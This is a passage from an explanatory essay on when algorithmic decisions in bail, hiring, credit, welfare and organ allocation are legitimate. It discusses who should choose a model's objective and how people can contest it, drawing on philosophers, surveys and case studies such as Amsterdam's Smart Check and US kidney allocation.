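Kleinberg and his co-authors warned that such a comparison can be unfair to judges. A judge may also care about violence, or about whether a defendant would lose a job, and a model built for one aim will look better when researchers measure only that aim. They found that the model could also serve some other aims, such as preventing violent crime, but they could test only aims they had thought of and could measure. The simulation also assumes that judges would follow the model, and Virginia's judges often did not follow theirs.

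Unaided human judgement can also be arbitrary and opaque. *Legitimacy and automated decisions* (Chomanski, 2022) cites evidence that juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences after their local football team unexpectedly lost. In one study of bail, judges said they considered a defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. If judges' stated reasons are so unreliable, replacing judges with an opaque model may reduce transparency less than it seems to.

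Chomanski makes the point with a story about a queen who judges criminal cases and has ordinary human biases. She takes advice from a sage who never explains herself, and independent auditors find that the queen's verdicts have become more accurate. They later find that the sage alone is more accurate still, so the queen defers to her whenever the two women disagree. Chomanski argues that we would welcome a queen who became equally accurate through an instinct she couldn't put into words, so we should also accept her deferring to the sage. He assumes that the extra accuracy doesn't bring extra bias.

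The story is persuasive about verdicts because a defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and auditors can check which. They couldn't check in the same way how many missed court dates would justify jailing one more person. The story also has the queen on the throne before the sage arrives, so it explains why a ruler might take advice but not what makes her the ruler.

Raz's account has a similar limit. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* distinguishes theoretical authority, which concerns what to believe, from practical authority, which concerns what to do, and applies Raz's analysis to the practical kind. A risk score has at most theoretical authority. It may give the judge good reason to believe that a defendant will miss court, but she still needs a right to jail him. Giving her a better forecast also doesn't necessarily help the defendant act on his own reasons, though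 a text message reminding him of the court date might.

### An argument from disagreement

The case against treating optimality as a source of legitimacy can be set out in four steps:

1. A decision is optimal only relative to an objective.
2. Citizens reasonably disagree about which objectives institutions should pursue.
3. If citizens reasonably disagree about an objective, the fact that a decision serves it best doesn't give anyone the right to impose that decision on them.
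4. Optimality therefore can't settle who may impose a decision.

The opening claim follows from what "optimal" means. The New York model, for instance, can't determine whether the city should aim for fewer missed court dates or fewer people in jail.

Even so, disagreement about objectives doesn't always matter. Suppose judges now jail 100 people and 100 others miss court. A rule that jails 80 and leads to 85 missed dates is better on both counts, so nobody who cares only about those two things has a reason to prefer the present system. But the city could also improve on the present system with a rule that jails 60 and leads to 99 missed dates, or one that jails 99 and leads to 76. To choose among the three rules, the city has to decide how much a missed court date matters compared with someone's time in jail.

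How much people reasonably disagree depends on the subject. König and Wenzelburger (2020), in *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*, argue that politics has no "ground truth", or record of correct answers, for an algorithm to learn from. A model can learn from past loans which borrowers defaulted, but no dataset contains the right policy on abortion. Most people agree on some broad goals, such as higher employment and less crime, but they disagree when a policy that reduces crime also restricts civil liberties. The disagreement must also be reasonable to count, so a citizen who wanted courts to jail people for their race would have no claim to have that objective considered.

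The step from disagreement to the lack of a right is the most controversial. Estlund supports it by asking anyone who claims power on the basis of knowledge, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from expertise to power the expert/boss fallacy. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of a brilliant investor whose friend spends recklessly. The investor would manage the friend's money better, but this doesn't entitle the investor to take it over.

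That example is easier than bail because the money belongs to the friend, whereas a defendant's release affects other people. Somebody has to make bail decisions. Philosophers such as Richard Arneson hold that the right to exercise power comes from using it well. If one system would spare thousands of people a needless stay in jail, asking who authorised it can seem perverse.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, replies that good results can outweigh an objection to someone's power without removing it. Citizens have a reason to overthrow even a wise and kindly dictator. Stone and Mittelstadt make a similar point about apartheid South Africa, whose government was plainly illegitimate but was still justified in enforcing the law against murder. Good results can therefore be a reason to leave a decision in force even if the people who made it had no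 right to make it.

Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance. But he denies that knowing best gives anyone the right to rule, because citizens can reasonably dispute who knows best. Testing a decision algorithm's predictions on new cases doesn't resolve this dispute, because the test shows only who predicts the chosen target best, not whose choice of target should count.

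Citizens also disagree about procedures, such as whether to use proportional representation, so a defender of optimality could object that the argument from disagreement undermines elections too. Part of the answer is that people who disagree about what to decide can still agree on rules for deciding, as König and Wenzelburger emphasise. Elections also give the losing side an equal vote and a chance to reverse the decision later, while someone who loses to an expert's objective gets neither. An equal vote and a chance of reversal help less when a minority loses every time, which is one reason democracies also protect individual rights. The argument from disagreement therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that the right to impose an optimal decision has to come from something other than its being optimal.

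### Reasons that citizens could accept

One possible source of that right is the quality of an institution's reasons. The philosopher John Rawls argued that the state should justify its basic rules by public reasons, which all reasonable citizens could accept whatever their religion or moral outlook. Reuben Binns proposed in 2018 that public reason could also limit what decision-makers may do with algorithms. When a bank or court disagrees with the person it is judging, it would have to defend its system with public reasons.

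Stone and Mittelstadt object that Rawls developed this test for fundamental questions, such as which liberties a constitution should protect. Designers face much more detailed questions, which public reasons often can't settle. The officials in Philadelphia who treated missing a murderer as ten times as bad as flagging someone needlessly could have appealed to public safety and personal liberty, which are both public reasons. But someone could use the same reasons to defend a ratio of 5:1 or 20:1. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that public reason may settle more questions when a system has become part of society's basic structure, or when everyone it affects shares a professional outlook.

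Public reason can still rule out some objectives. Under it, a parole board couldn't defend a model that favoured churchgoers by arguing that faith is good for the soul. But public reason permits a wide range of objectives, and the institution needs some other way to choose among them.

John Danaher argues that rule by algorithm, which he called "algocracy" in 2016, undermines legitimacy. As Chomanski reconstructs the argument, government decisions are legitimate only if people understand them and take an informed part in them, and algorithms prevent both because they are opaque.

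Chomanski considers this too strong and proposes a weaker claim, that a lack of understanding is a reason to think a decision less legitimate. He also argues that governments can't satisfy even the weaker requirement just by publishing their code. He imagines a city that must consult the public before it changes a law and holds a meeting that is open to anyone, but in a place that people can reach only by helicopter, so hardly anyone can attend. Learning to read a complex algorithm is also expensive, and the poorer people whom welfare and policing algorithms often target are least able to afford it.

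He then weakens the objection further by pointing out that voters know little about most policies, because one vote rarely changes anything and studying them takes time. If voters don't understand how the government makes decisions now, he suggests, they may lose little if it uses algorithms.

That would follow if every voter had to understand each system personally. Lazar's more realistic requirement, which he calls publicity, is that reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether those who govern them are following proper rules and have the right to exercise their power. He calls following proper rules "legitimacy" and having that right "authority". Few people check their local council's accounts, but it matters that a journalist or an opposition party can.

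Lazar illustrates the point with a town that uses a computer to choose 100 litter wardens in secret and keeps no record of the choice. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. The passer-by can't tell a real warden from an impostor, so Lazar argues that the order gives them no reason to obey and that the town has failed to give its wardens authority.

Lazar wants a government to be able to say which rules a system applies, what data the system learned from and whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result. The government should also be able to show who made the important choices and who authorised them to do so. These explanations don't require anyone to trace billions of calculations. Lazar argues that institutions owe them mainly to the political community, but also to the individual. This goes beyond credit laws in Europe and the United States, under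 which explanations mostly go to the person a lender refuses.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk sees a danger in explaining decisions only to the individuals affected. Suppose a child protection agency tells parents that they could get their child back if they moved house or stopped drinking. The parents know what to do, but they can't ask whether the system's standards make sense, and the agency has gained influence over how they live. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system by standards that citizens have set through politics.

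Some might object that accuracy matters more than explanation, because most patients would choose a treatment that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar answers that researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, and that patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors, who want them to recover. A defendant has no similar reason to trust a prosecutor or a software company. Researchers can't run the same kind of trial on detention, although they can still learn something about groups of defendants, as the comparison of New York's lenient and strict judges shows.

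Chomanski's evidence suggests that human judges are opaque too. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* responds that an algorithm usually replaces part of a bureaucracy rather than one person's private thoughts. Bureaucracies have written rules, records and appeals because individual officials are inconsistent and hard to read. The opacity of human judgement therefore doesn't excuse an institution that drops those protections when it buys an algorithm.

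### Can a legislature delegate the calculation?

A legislature can answer the argument from disagreement by choosing the objective and leaving the arithmetic to a tool. The tool's decisions would then be legitimate because elected representatives had authorised them. Stone and Mittelstadt compare this with insurance. Parliament and its regulators decide who may sell insurance, how much capital insurers must hold and which kinds of discrimination are illegal, but they don't set individual premiums.

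König and Wenzelburger think such delegation suits tasks with clear, stable objectives and many similar cases, such as forecasting how many elderly people in each district will need help, as some Danish municipalities do. It doesn't suit deciding how much a city should spend on the elderly rather than on schools, because the council would first have to decide how much each matters.

Delegation also fails if the legislature leaves the important choices open. If a law tells courts to "use a scientific tool to protect the public", somebody else, often the developer, has to choose the target, the prediction period and the cost ratio. Lazar observes that the head of Northpointe could tell its engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness and so affect bail decisions in dozens of places. Previously, nobody could have done that without going through legislatures or courts.

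A more precise law might name failure to appear in court as the target, cap the share of defendants whom courts may detain, and require a public review every two years. Legislators may have good political reasons to avoid such precision. Members who all support "public safety and fair treatment" might never agree on a number, and vague wording lets them pass a law anyway. Delegating to an algorithm makes this compromise harder to sustain, because the software requires a number.

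Even a precise law doesn't help if the software applies a different rule. Lazar's example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits. The law based benefits on income in each fortnight, but the system averaged income over longer periods, a calculation Parliament had never authorised. Suppose someone earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for six months, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the next six. Averaging made it look as though they had earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year, and so had hidden income while claiming.

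Chomanski's view that legitimacy comes in degrees helps here because real delegation is rarely complete. A court that follows a detailed statute has a better claim to legitimacy than one that follows a vague statute, and both have a better claim than a court that relies on a secret formula no legislator has considered. Stone and Mittelstadt likewise accept that democracies in which the rich have more influence can still confer some legitimacy; otherwise, hardly any government decision would have any.

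But a court can't partly detain someone, so people still have to decide how much legitimacy is enough. It seems reasonable to demand more as the consequences become more serious. Chomanski quotes Danaher's own suggestion that governments might defer to algorithms in choosing whose taxes to audit, since better tax collection pays for valuable services. An unnecessary audit is unpleasant, but the taxpayer can settle it by showing receipts. A loosely worded mandate might be enough for choosing audits but far from enough for detention.

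### Failing on its own terms

Wang and colleagues ask whether predictive optimisation delivers the benefits its developers promise. They searched 387 news reports, papers, competition pages and other sources, and found 47 possible examples. They chose eight that had serious consequences, were in wide use and had enough documentation to study. These included COMPAS, HireVue's hiring software, Upstart's lending model and a tool for screening reports of child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Developers typically promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to those promises.

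| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out only because of a planned move to another city |
| The target may not measure what matters | Records show arrests rather than crimes |
| The people assessed may differ from those in the training data | In some places that used one bail tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
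| Some outcomes are hard to predict | A hospital tool for predicting sepsis had an AUC of 0.63 in an outside study, although its maker had claimed 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Adjusting an algorithm can't remove the causes of unequal performance between groups | Oregon withdrew a child welfare tool after criticism of racial bias in the similar one in Allegheny County |
| A proper appeals process uses up the promised savings | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and many could not get wrong data corrected |
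| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age |

Wang and colleagues conclude that all seven objections apply to all eight systems, but the strength of the evidence varies. In the 2023 draft, their table has concrete evidence for 22 of the 56 combinations of system and objection, and partial or circumstantial evidence for the other 34. For one life insurance tool, the evidence is partial on every objection. They attribute many of the gaps to companies' secrecy, which is plausible. They picked the eight systems for their importance rather than at random, so the table alone can't show that every such system has these faults. Their broader conclusion relies on the argument that the faults come from the way people build predictive models.

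Wang and colleagues want developers and the institutions that use the tools to bear the burden of proof. At present, campaigners and journalists have to show that each new system does harm. Wang and colleagues offer 27 questions that a developer should answer first, and would stop projects whose developers can't answer them satisfactorily.

The draft calls predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate", and the project's website says that people should consider any application illegitimate unless the developer justifies it. The abstract of the 2024 journal version says instead that the objections to predictive optimisation "cause it to fail on its own terms". The newer wording fits the evidence better. A tool that is less accurate than its maker promised has failed by the maker's standard, but a court might still have the right to use it, just as it has the right to rely on fallible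 witnesses.

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how well someone uses power, not why that person should have it. Critics who attack a system only for falling short on these points may imply that it would be legitimate if its developers fixed those failings. Wang and colleagues guard against this by treating the promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency as minimum conditions. They argue that the public has put up with these systems because of those promises, so an institution that breaks them exceeds the power people entrusted to it.

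One of their examples helps separate the two issues. An imaginary state, West Dakota, replaces its minimum driving age with a model that predicts each applicant's risk of an accident. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers, with 10% more of them licensed. Then families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, the model turns out to be less accurate than expected, and rejected teenagers can't find out why they were rejected. Now suppose none of this went wrong and the state met both targets. A careful 17-year-old with a low score could still ask who had decided that the state may judge her by her neighbours' accidents. If the voters had debated and approved the scheme, the state would have an answer, though she might still think it unfair.

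Defenders of prediction can reply that placing the burden of proof only on new tools protects whatever institutions already do. In the New York records, judges jailed people in roughly 200,000 cases. If the simulation is correct, the city could have avoided 41.9% of those detentions, or about 84,000, without more missed court dates. A rule that blocks a model until its developer has answered every question also harms people, although they are harder to identify. Ludwig and colleagues found large benefits from several public algorithms, which supports the same argument.

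Wang and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would either share its flaws or cause other serious harm. They suggest alternatives such as simpler rules or a lottery among everyone who meets a basic standard, but they believe lotteries may be wrong for bail, where equal treatment is especially important. The fairest version of their proposal would make judges and officials justify their present practice by answering the same questions. Developers should still answer first about a new tool, because they know how it works and chose to sell it.

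### Do private lenders and employers need legitimacy?

Nora had no vote over the company that rejected her, and few people think she should have had one. Stone and Mittelstadt agree that employers and lenders often need no new permission to use an algorithm. Elected governments have already passed laws that let firms choose their staff and customers within limits, and those laws can give a firm's decisions all the legitimacy they need.

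In their view, the situation changes when automation creates a new relationship of power, either because an outside company starts making choices that used to belong to the employer or because the software lets the employer do something substantially different. Nora's employer has long been free to prefer people who stay. But a vendor that sets the same standard for thousands of employers has power that no single recruiter had, and that legislators may never have considered.

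Firms might answer that applicants consent. Valid consent requires information and a reasonable alternative, and Nora may have had neither. She probably didn't know how the model worked, and may not have known there was one. If most employers in her field screen applicants with software, she can avoid it only by giving up that kind of work. Stone and Mittelstadt add that poorer people usually have fewer alternatives, so they are the most likely to face these systems without freely agreeing to them. Consent is a better justification when little is at stake, as with an app that recommends films.

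*When is automated decision making legitimate?* holds firms to a more demanding standard of justification. US law generally requires the government to have a rational basis for its decisions, but lets companies make foolish ones, on the theory that better-run competitors will replace them. The chapter argues that people still rightly object to an employer that chooses staff by the colour of their shoes, because treating a serious decision so lightly disrespects the applicants, even if they can apply elsewhere. Creel and Hellman, by contrast, see no general duty to have a good rule. The chapter's argument is a persuasive reason for firms to explain their standards, but it doesn't show that they need democratic approval for each one.

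Wang and colleagues suggest that a decision needs more legitimacy when people have little choice, when the consequences are severe, and when it imposes a burden instead of withholding an opportunity. By these tests, a shop that sends holiday offers to likely travellers needs very little legitimacy, and a small employer needs somewhat more. Credit scoring is harder to judge. A borrower can try several lenders, but if they all use the same score, the company that produces it affects every application.

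Legislators can regulate such companies as they do insurers, by setting limits and leaving individual decisions to the firm. They can also keep those limits loose. If the CFPB is right that equal credit law contains no effects test, lenders may have a legitimate power to use models that unintentionally disadvantage one racial group, but the people they refuse can still argue that this is unfair.

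## Who should choose the objective, and how can it be contested?

Legislators can choose an algorithm's objectives themselves, give the people affected a say, or set limits on the companies that make the choice. Researchers have mostly studied the narrower question of what makes people accept an algorithm's decision.

### What people accept

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) interviewed 19 people in a British city about fictional cases in which a computer refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance. Some objected to any judgement based on statistics about other people, and one of them supplied the paper's title, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*. Others accepted a refusal if the explanation showed what the applicant could have done differently.

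The researchers then compared four styles of explanation online: how much each fact counted, what change would have reversed the decision, a description of a similar past customer, and statistics for people of the same age or sex. Among 325 people who each saw one style or none, the style made little difference to how fair the decisions seemed. Another 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same applicant. They tended to rate the process as less fair when the explanation described a past customer than when it identified a change that would have reversed the decision.

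Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, compared how process and outcome affect the perceived legitimacy of firms' decisions. In nine online surveys of about 380 to 540 Americans each, respondents read short descriptions of decisions and rated each one's legitimacy from −100 to 100.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal mentioned | 33 | −4 |
| Appeal available | 36 | 18 |
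| Decision partly based on race, no appeal mentioned | −34 | −44 |
| Decision partly based on race, appeal available | −25 | −33 |

An appeal offset more than half of the loss from a bad outcome, but it couldn't make a decision that used race acceptable. Other safeguards had less effect. In one survey, people rated decisions with an audit, an impact assessment or a professional overseer lower than decisions where the firm only disclosed that it used a computer.

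People may value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, or because it treats them with respect. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose eight times between two hiring systems with randomly varied features. Having a human make the final decision raised a system's chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. An appeal added 16 points, and an independent bias audit added 7. The appeal was worth about as much when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants as when it rejected 30%. This suggests that people value appeals for more than correcting errors, although some may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many errors.

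These findings are relevant to legitimacy because people who face a decision may notice harms that its designers missed, and a rule that nearly everyone rejects is unlikely to rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. But acceptance can rise without any change in who holds power. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) showed 181 people policy decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who first explored a display of other participants' views and experiences considered the decisions more legitimate, although they had no more influence over them. In *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found that explanations of any kind increased trust, but a police force with a bad objective could use the same methods.

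People may also go along with a system whose legitimacy they doubt. In the job seekers' study, 8% doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it. None of these experiments varied who had chosen the objective, so they can't show whether people would care who chose it.

### Vendors, agencies and lawmakers

Many public bodies lack the data or staff to build a model. As Liu and colleagues note, they often have to use a publicly available tool or buy one, and its objective has usually already been chosen. A vendor may understand prediction better than its customers do, but it answers to them and its owners rather than to the people it scores. Outsourcing can also reduce the blame an agency receives. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* reports a Dutch experiment with 2,483 people, who held public bodies less responsible for an algorithm's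 discrimination if an outside company had developed it. An agency can keep control of the objective by writing the target variable and cost ratio into the contract, provided it has staff who can work them out.

An agency that chooses its own objective knows what its programme is for, and elected politicians can replace its leaders. But it may undercount the burdens on other people, as Philadelphia's officials probably did. *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* (Hatipoğlu) describes a British algorithm that flagged about 200,000 housing benefit claims for review. Two-thirds of the high-risk referrals were legitimate claims. A needless review takes some staff time but may cause the claimant weeks of worry.

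In public rulemaking, an agency must publish a draft and consider comments before it decides. Courts can enforce these steps, as one did in a case about Arkansas's home-care formula. But the agency still makes the decision. The CFPB, for example, adopted its credit rule unchanged even though most comments opposed it.

Legislatures and voters have a stronger claim to choose the objective, but they usually decide on whole systems. New Jersey largely replaced money bail with a system that uses risk assessment, while California's voters rejected a similar change, Proposition 25. A Californian who supported risk assessment but wanted a higher threshold for detention could vote only yes or no.

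### Letting people's models vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries. For each donation, its staff had to weigh a short drive for the volunteer against greater need further away. In the WeBuildAI project, published in 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues let donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff build the algorithm that would rank recipients.

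Each participant first built a model of their own views. They repeatedly chose between two recipients, described by facts such as distance, local poverty and the time since the last donation. A computer then fitted a model to their choices. Participants also wrote their own scoring rules, compared them with the fitted model, and kept whichever better matched their beliefs.

For each new donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipient organisations. A voting rule called the Borda count combined the rankings by giving an organisation more points the higher it was placed. Participants also chose the weight of each group's votes, giving the charity's staff the most and donors the least. Staff saw the highest-ranked organisations and made the final choice.

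When the researchers ran the algorithm on past donations, it sent food to poorer areas than the staff had, with journeys of about the same length. WeBuildAI shows that people without technical training can help to set an objective, and that they don't have to agree on one first. But only organisations represented the people who would eat the food. The study also had few participants, and the charity was willing to share control with them.

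### Ten years of argument about kidneys

David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes a much larger case, which produced a rule for every transplant hospital in the United States. The national system had long ranked patients for donated kidneys mainly by how long they had waited. In the early 2000s, a committee of mostly transplant professionals began to reconsider this.

At a public meeting in Dallas in 2007, the committee discussed giving more weight to the extra years of life each patient could expect from a transplant. If a kidney would give a 30-year-old 15 more years and a 60-year-old six, the younger patient would usually come first. This objective would save more years of life, but critics said it was unfair to older patients. In 2011 the committee suggested matching most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. It dropped this idea after federal officials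 raised concerns about age discrimination.

The rule that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. The 20% of kidneys likely to last longest went first to the 20% of patients likely to live longest after a transplant, and waiting time remained important for the rest. The rule also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if a hospital had put the patient on the list later. This helped Black patients, who had often joined the list late.

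The participants could argue about consequences because researchers simulated how each proposal would affect different groups. Later reports let people check the actual effects. But the process took about ten years, and patients had much less influence than the professionals on the committee. It also left in place a formula that made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than those of other patients with the same test results, which could delay their getting on the waiting list. The transplant network banned this formula in 2022, and in 2023 it began requiring hospitals to restore the waiting time Black patients had lost.

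### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, advocates for welfare recipients objected to the purpose of a model called Smart Check as well as its errors. The city began developing it in 2021 to select welfare applications for investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model used 15 data points and was trained on past applications and whether each had needed further investigation. It labelled each new application "research-worthy" or not, and an employee checked the label.

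The designers worked hard to make the model fair. They left out sensitive facts such as nationality and gender, chose a type of model people could inspect, and consulted outside experts. When tests showed that the model wrongly flagged too many migrants and men, they changed the weights of past cases in the training data.

The city also consulted its Participation Council, which represents people on benefits. The council feared discrimination and disliked treating people who ask for help as suspects. It came to oppose the project, but its advice wasn't binding, and the city ran a pilot with real applications from April to July 2023.

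The bias changed direction in the pilot, where the model unfairly flagged Dutch nationals and women, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary says the city concluded that the system was "still not fair and effective". The city then abandoned it.

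Adjusting the weights could change who was wrongly flagged, but even a model with equal error rates for every group would have treated applicants as suspects, which was what the council objected to. The city could reply that its employees were already choosing whom to investigate, perhaps with biases. The city stopped because the model failed the city's own tests, so the case doesn't show that welfare recipients had the power to reject the objective.

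### The case against more participation

*The urban right to AI* (2026) adopts the planner Sherry Arnstein's 1969 definition of participation as a redistribution of power. By that standard, Amsterdam consulted its council without letting it participate. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) cites a review that found little research on whether public involvement changes who has power. Participants may also lack knowledge. Few people can guess how a weight on life expectancy will affect patients aged 60, which is why the kidney simulations were useful.

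Participants with power might use it harshly. Most voters will never claim welfare, so they might accept many needless investigations to catch one more cheat. *The urban right to AI* therefore judges city systems by whether residents have real authority and people are protected from discriminatory or punitive arrangements. These protections are constraints that a majority can't trade away for a better result on its own objective.

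Combining people's views raises a mathematical difficulty too. Suppose five participants' models rank three organisations for a donation. Three models rank the pantry first, the shelter second and the youth club third. The other two rank the shelter first, the club second and the pantry third. The Borda count gives two points for first place and one for second.

| | Points with all three open | Points if the club is closed |
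|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Shelter | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Youth club | 2 × 1 = 2 | – |

The shelter wins when all three are open, but the pantry wins if the club closes, even though the club had no chance of getting the food and nobody changed their mind about the shelter or the pantry.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond the Borda count. Suppose a rule has to turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. The rule must rank A above B if everyone prefers A to B, and its ranking of A and B must depend only on how individuals rank those two. The only rules that meet these conditions make one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail. Whoever chooses the voting rule therefore influences the result. But committees and legislatures have the same problem, and a group can reduce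 it by agreeing on a rule before anyone knows whom it will favour.

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, published online in 2022, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that much AI doesn't raise the kind of question about legitimacy that calls for wide participation, and that participation often duplicates the work of existing institutions. He adds that participation takes time and money, which can make injustice worse, and that the public can overlook moral problems just as experts do. He would rather make the agencies that already govern AI more democratic.

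This is a strong argument against holding a public assembly for every algorithm. A charity can't spend ten years on a delivery rule, and people who work long hours or care for relatives are the least able to attend meetings. The argument is weaker against the kidney process, in which an existing institution opened its own decisions to the public. Himmelreich's proposal also needs a way for outsiders to find out that an agency has chosen a bad objective.

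### Who gets to see the objective

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to write technical documentation before selling them. These systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing. Under Annex IV, the documentation must cover "what the system is designed to optimise for" and give the reasons for the key design choices.

Few people will be able to read the system's documentation. The supplier has to keep it for ten years for national regulators, and public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask to see it, but a rejected applicant can't. The EU AI Act gives some people a right to ask whoever made the decision about the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the answer need not include the reasons for choosing the objective. A public database will contain a short description of most high-risk systems, with a closed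 section for law enforcement.

The EU has postponed the documentation duty for systems in these areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

ALGO-CARE, the checklist that Oswald and colleagues wrote for British police, goes further in some ways. Its eight headings are advisory, lawful, granularity, ownership, challengeable, accuracy, responsible and explainable. Its questions cover whether a tool's specification matches the force's policing aim, whether the force can justify the rates of false positives and false negatives, what happens to people when a forecast is wrong, and whether a contract with the tool's owner might limit accountability or evaluation.

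Answering these questions requires a justification, whereas Annex IV mainly requires a record. But ALGO-CARE is only guidance, and the force answers the questions itself. The questions under "challengeable" cover audits and telling people that the force uses the tool, but not how a suspect could dispute the definition of "high risk".

Disclosing more about the software wouldn't necessarily help. Durham police's HART contained more than 4.2 million decision points. Oswald and colleagues say the force could publish them, but that understanding them would take enormous effort. A suspect would learn more from a page that listed the offences HART counted as serious and explained how the force had ranked the possible errors.

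### Appealing against an objective

If Nora finds a wrong date in her application, a reviewer can correct it and run the score again. But correcting her file won't help if she argues that staying for a year doesn't make someone a good employee. If she is right, the company ought to rescore every applicant against a new target, and because there are only 50 vacancies, anyone who gains a job takes it from someone else. A reviewer who sees only her file can't hear from the other applicants affected and probably has no authority to change the target.

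Pamuk distinguishes five things that an institution might have to justify: the decision about one person, the rule behind it, the choice of what to optimise, how well the training achieved that, and the effects on society. She argues that existing methods of explanation concentrate on the first two. To challenge the choice of what to optimise, Nora would need to know the target variable, how the company weighs errors, and who would gain and lose under other reasonable targets. Obermeyer and colleagues made this last comparison for hospital patients by training models on three targets. Applicants rarely have the data to do this, so the institution would have to publish a comparison or let an independent analyst make one.

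She would also need a standard for judging the target. A target that leaves out many of the sickest patients is hard to defend in a health programme that exists to meet need. If the purpose itself is disputed, the standard would have to come from politics, as Pamuk argues.

British students won a dispute of this kind in 2020. The government had cancelled their A-level exams because of the pandemic and set grades with a formula based partly on each school's past results. One aim was to prevent grade inflation. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools got the biggest reductions. Pamuk points out that the formula was properly authorised and broke no anti-discrimination law. But the government had explained its aims, so people could connect them to the results. After protests, the government went back to teachers' grades, and two senior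 officials left their posts.

The students had the unusual advantages of all getting their results at the same time and being able to compare them with their teachers' predictions. People turned down by a bank or welfare office usually don't know one another and have no second opinion to compare with the score.

Publishing information about an algorithm doesn't by itself give people a forum for settling disputes about it. Allegheny County published much of the data and many details of its child welfare tool, and paid for outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased, and Pamuk says county officials have never publicly defended the value judgements behind it. She suggests forums such as legislative inquiries, livestreamed hearings and citizens' panels. To settle an appeal, a forum would need the power to make officials respond and change the rule for everyone,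 or a way to reach someone who has that power.

Courts can rule out an objective or a method. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system that combined government data to look for likely benefit and tax fraud, because it violated human rights. But courts usually leave the choice of a replacement to the government.

Private employers seldom face any such forum. Germany is a partial exception. Employers there need the consent of their works council, which employees elect, for their guidelines for selecting recruits, and since 2021 the law has said explicitly that this includes guidelines drawn up with AI. A works council could therefore refuse a rule that treats length of stay as merit. But it represents the company's existing employees, so Nora would have no vote.
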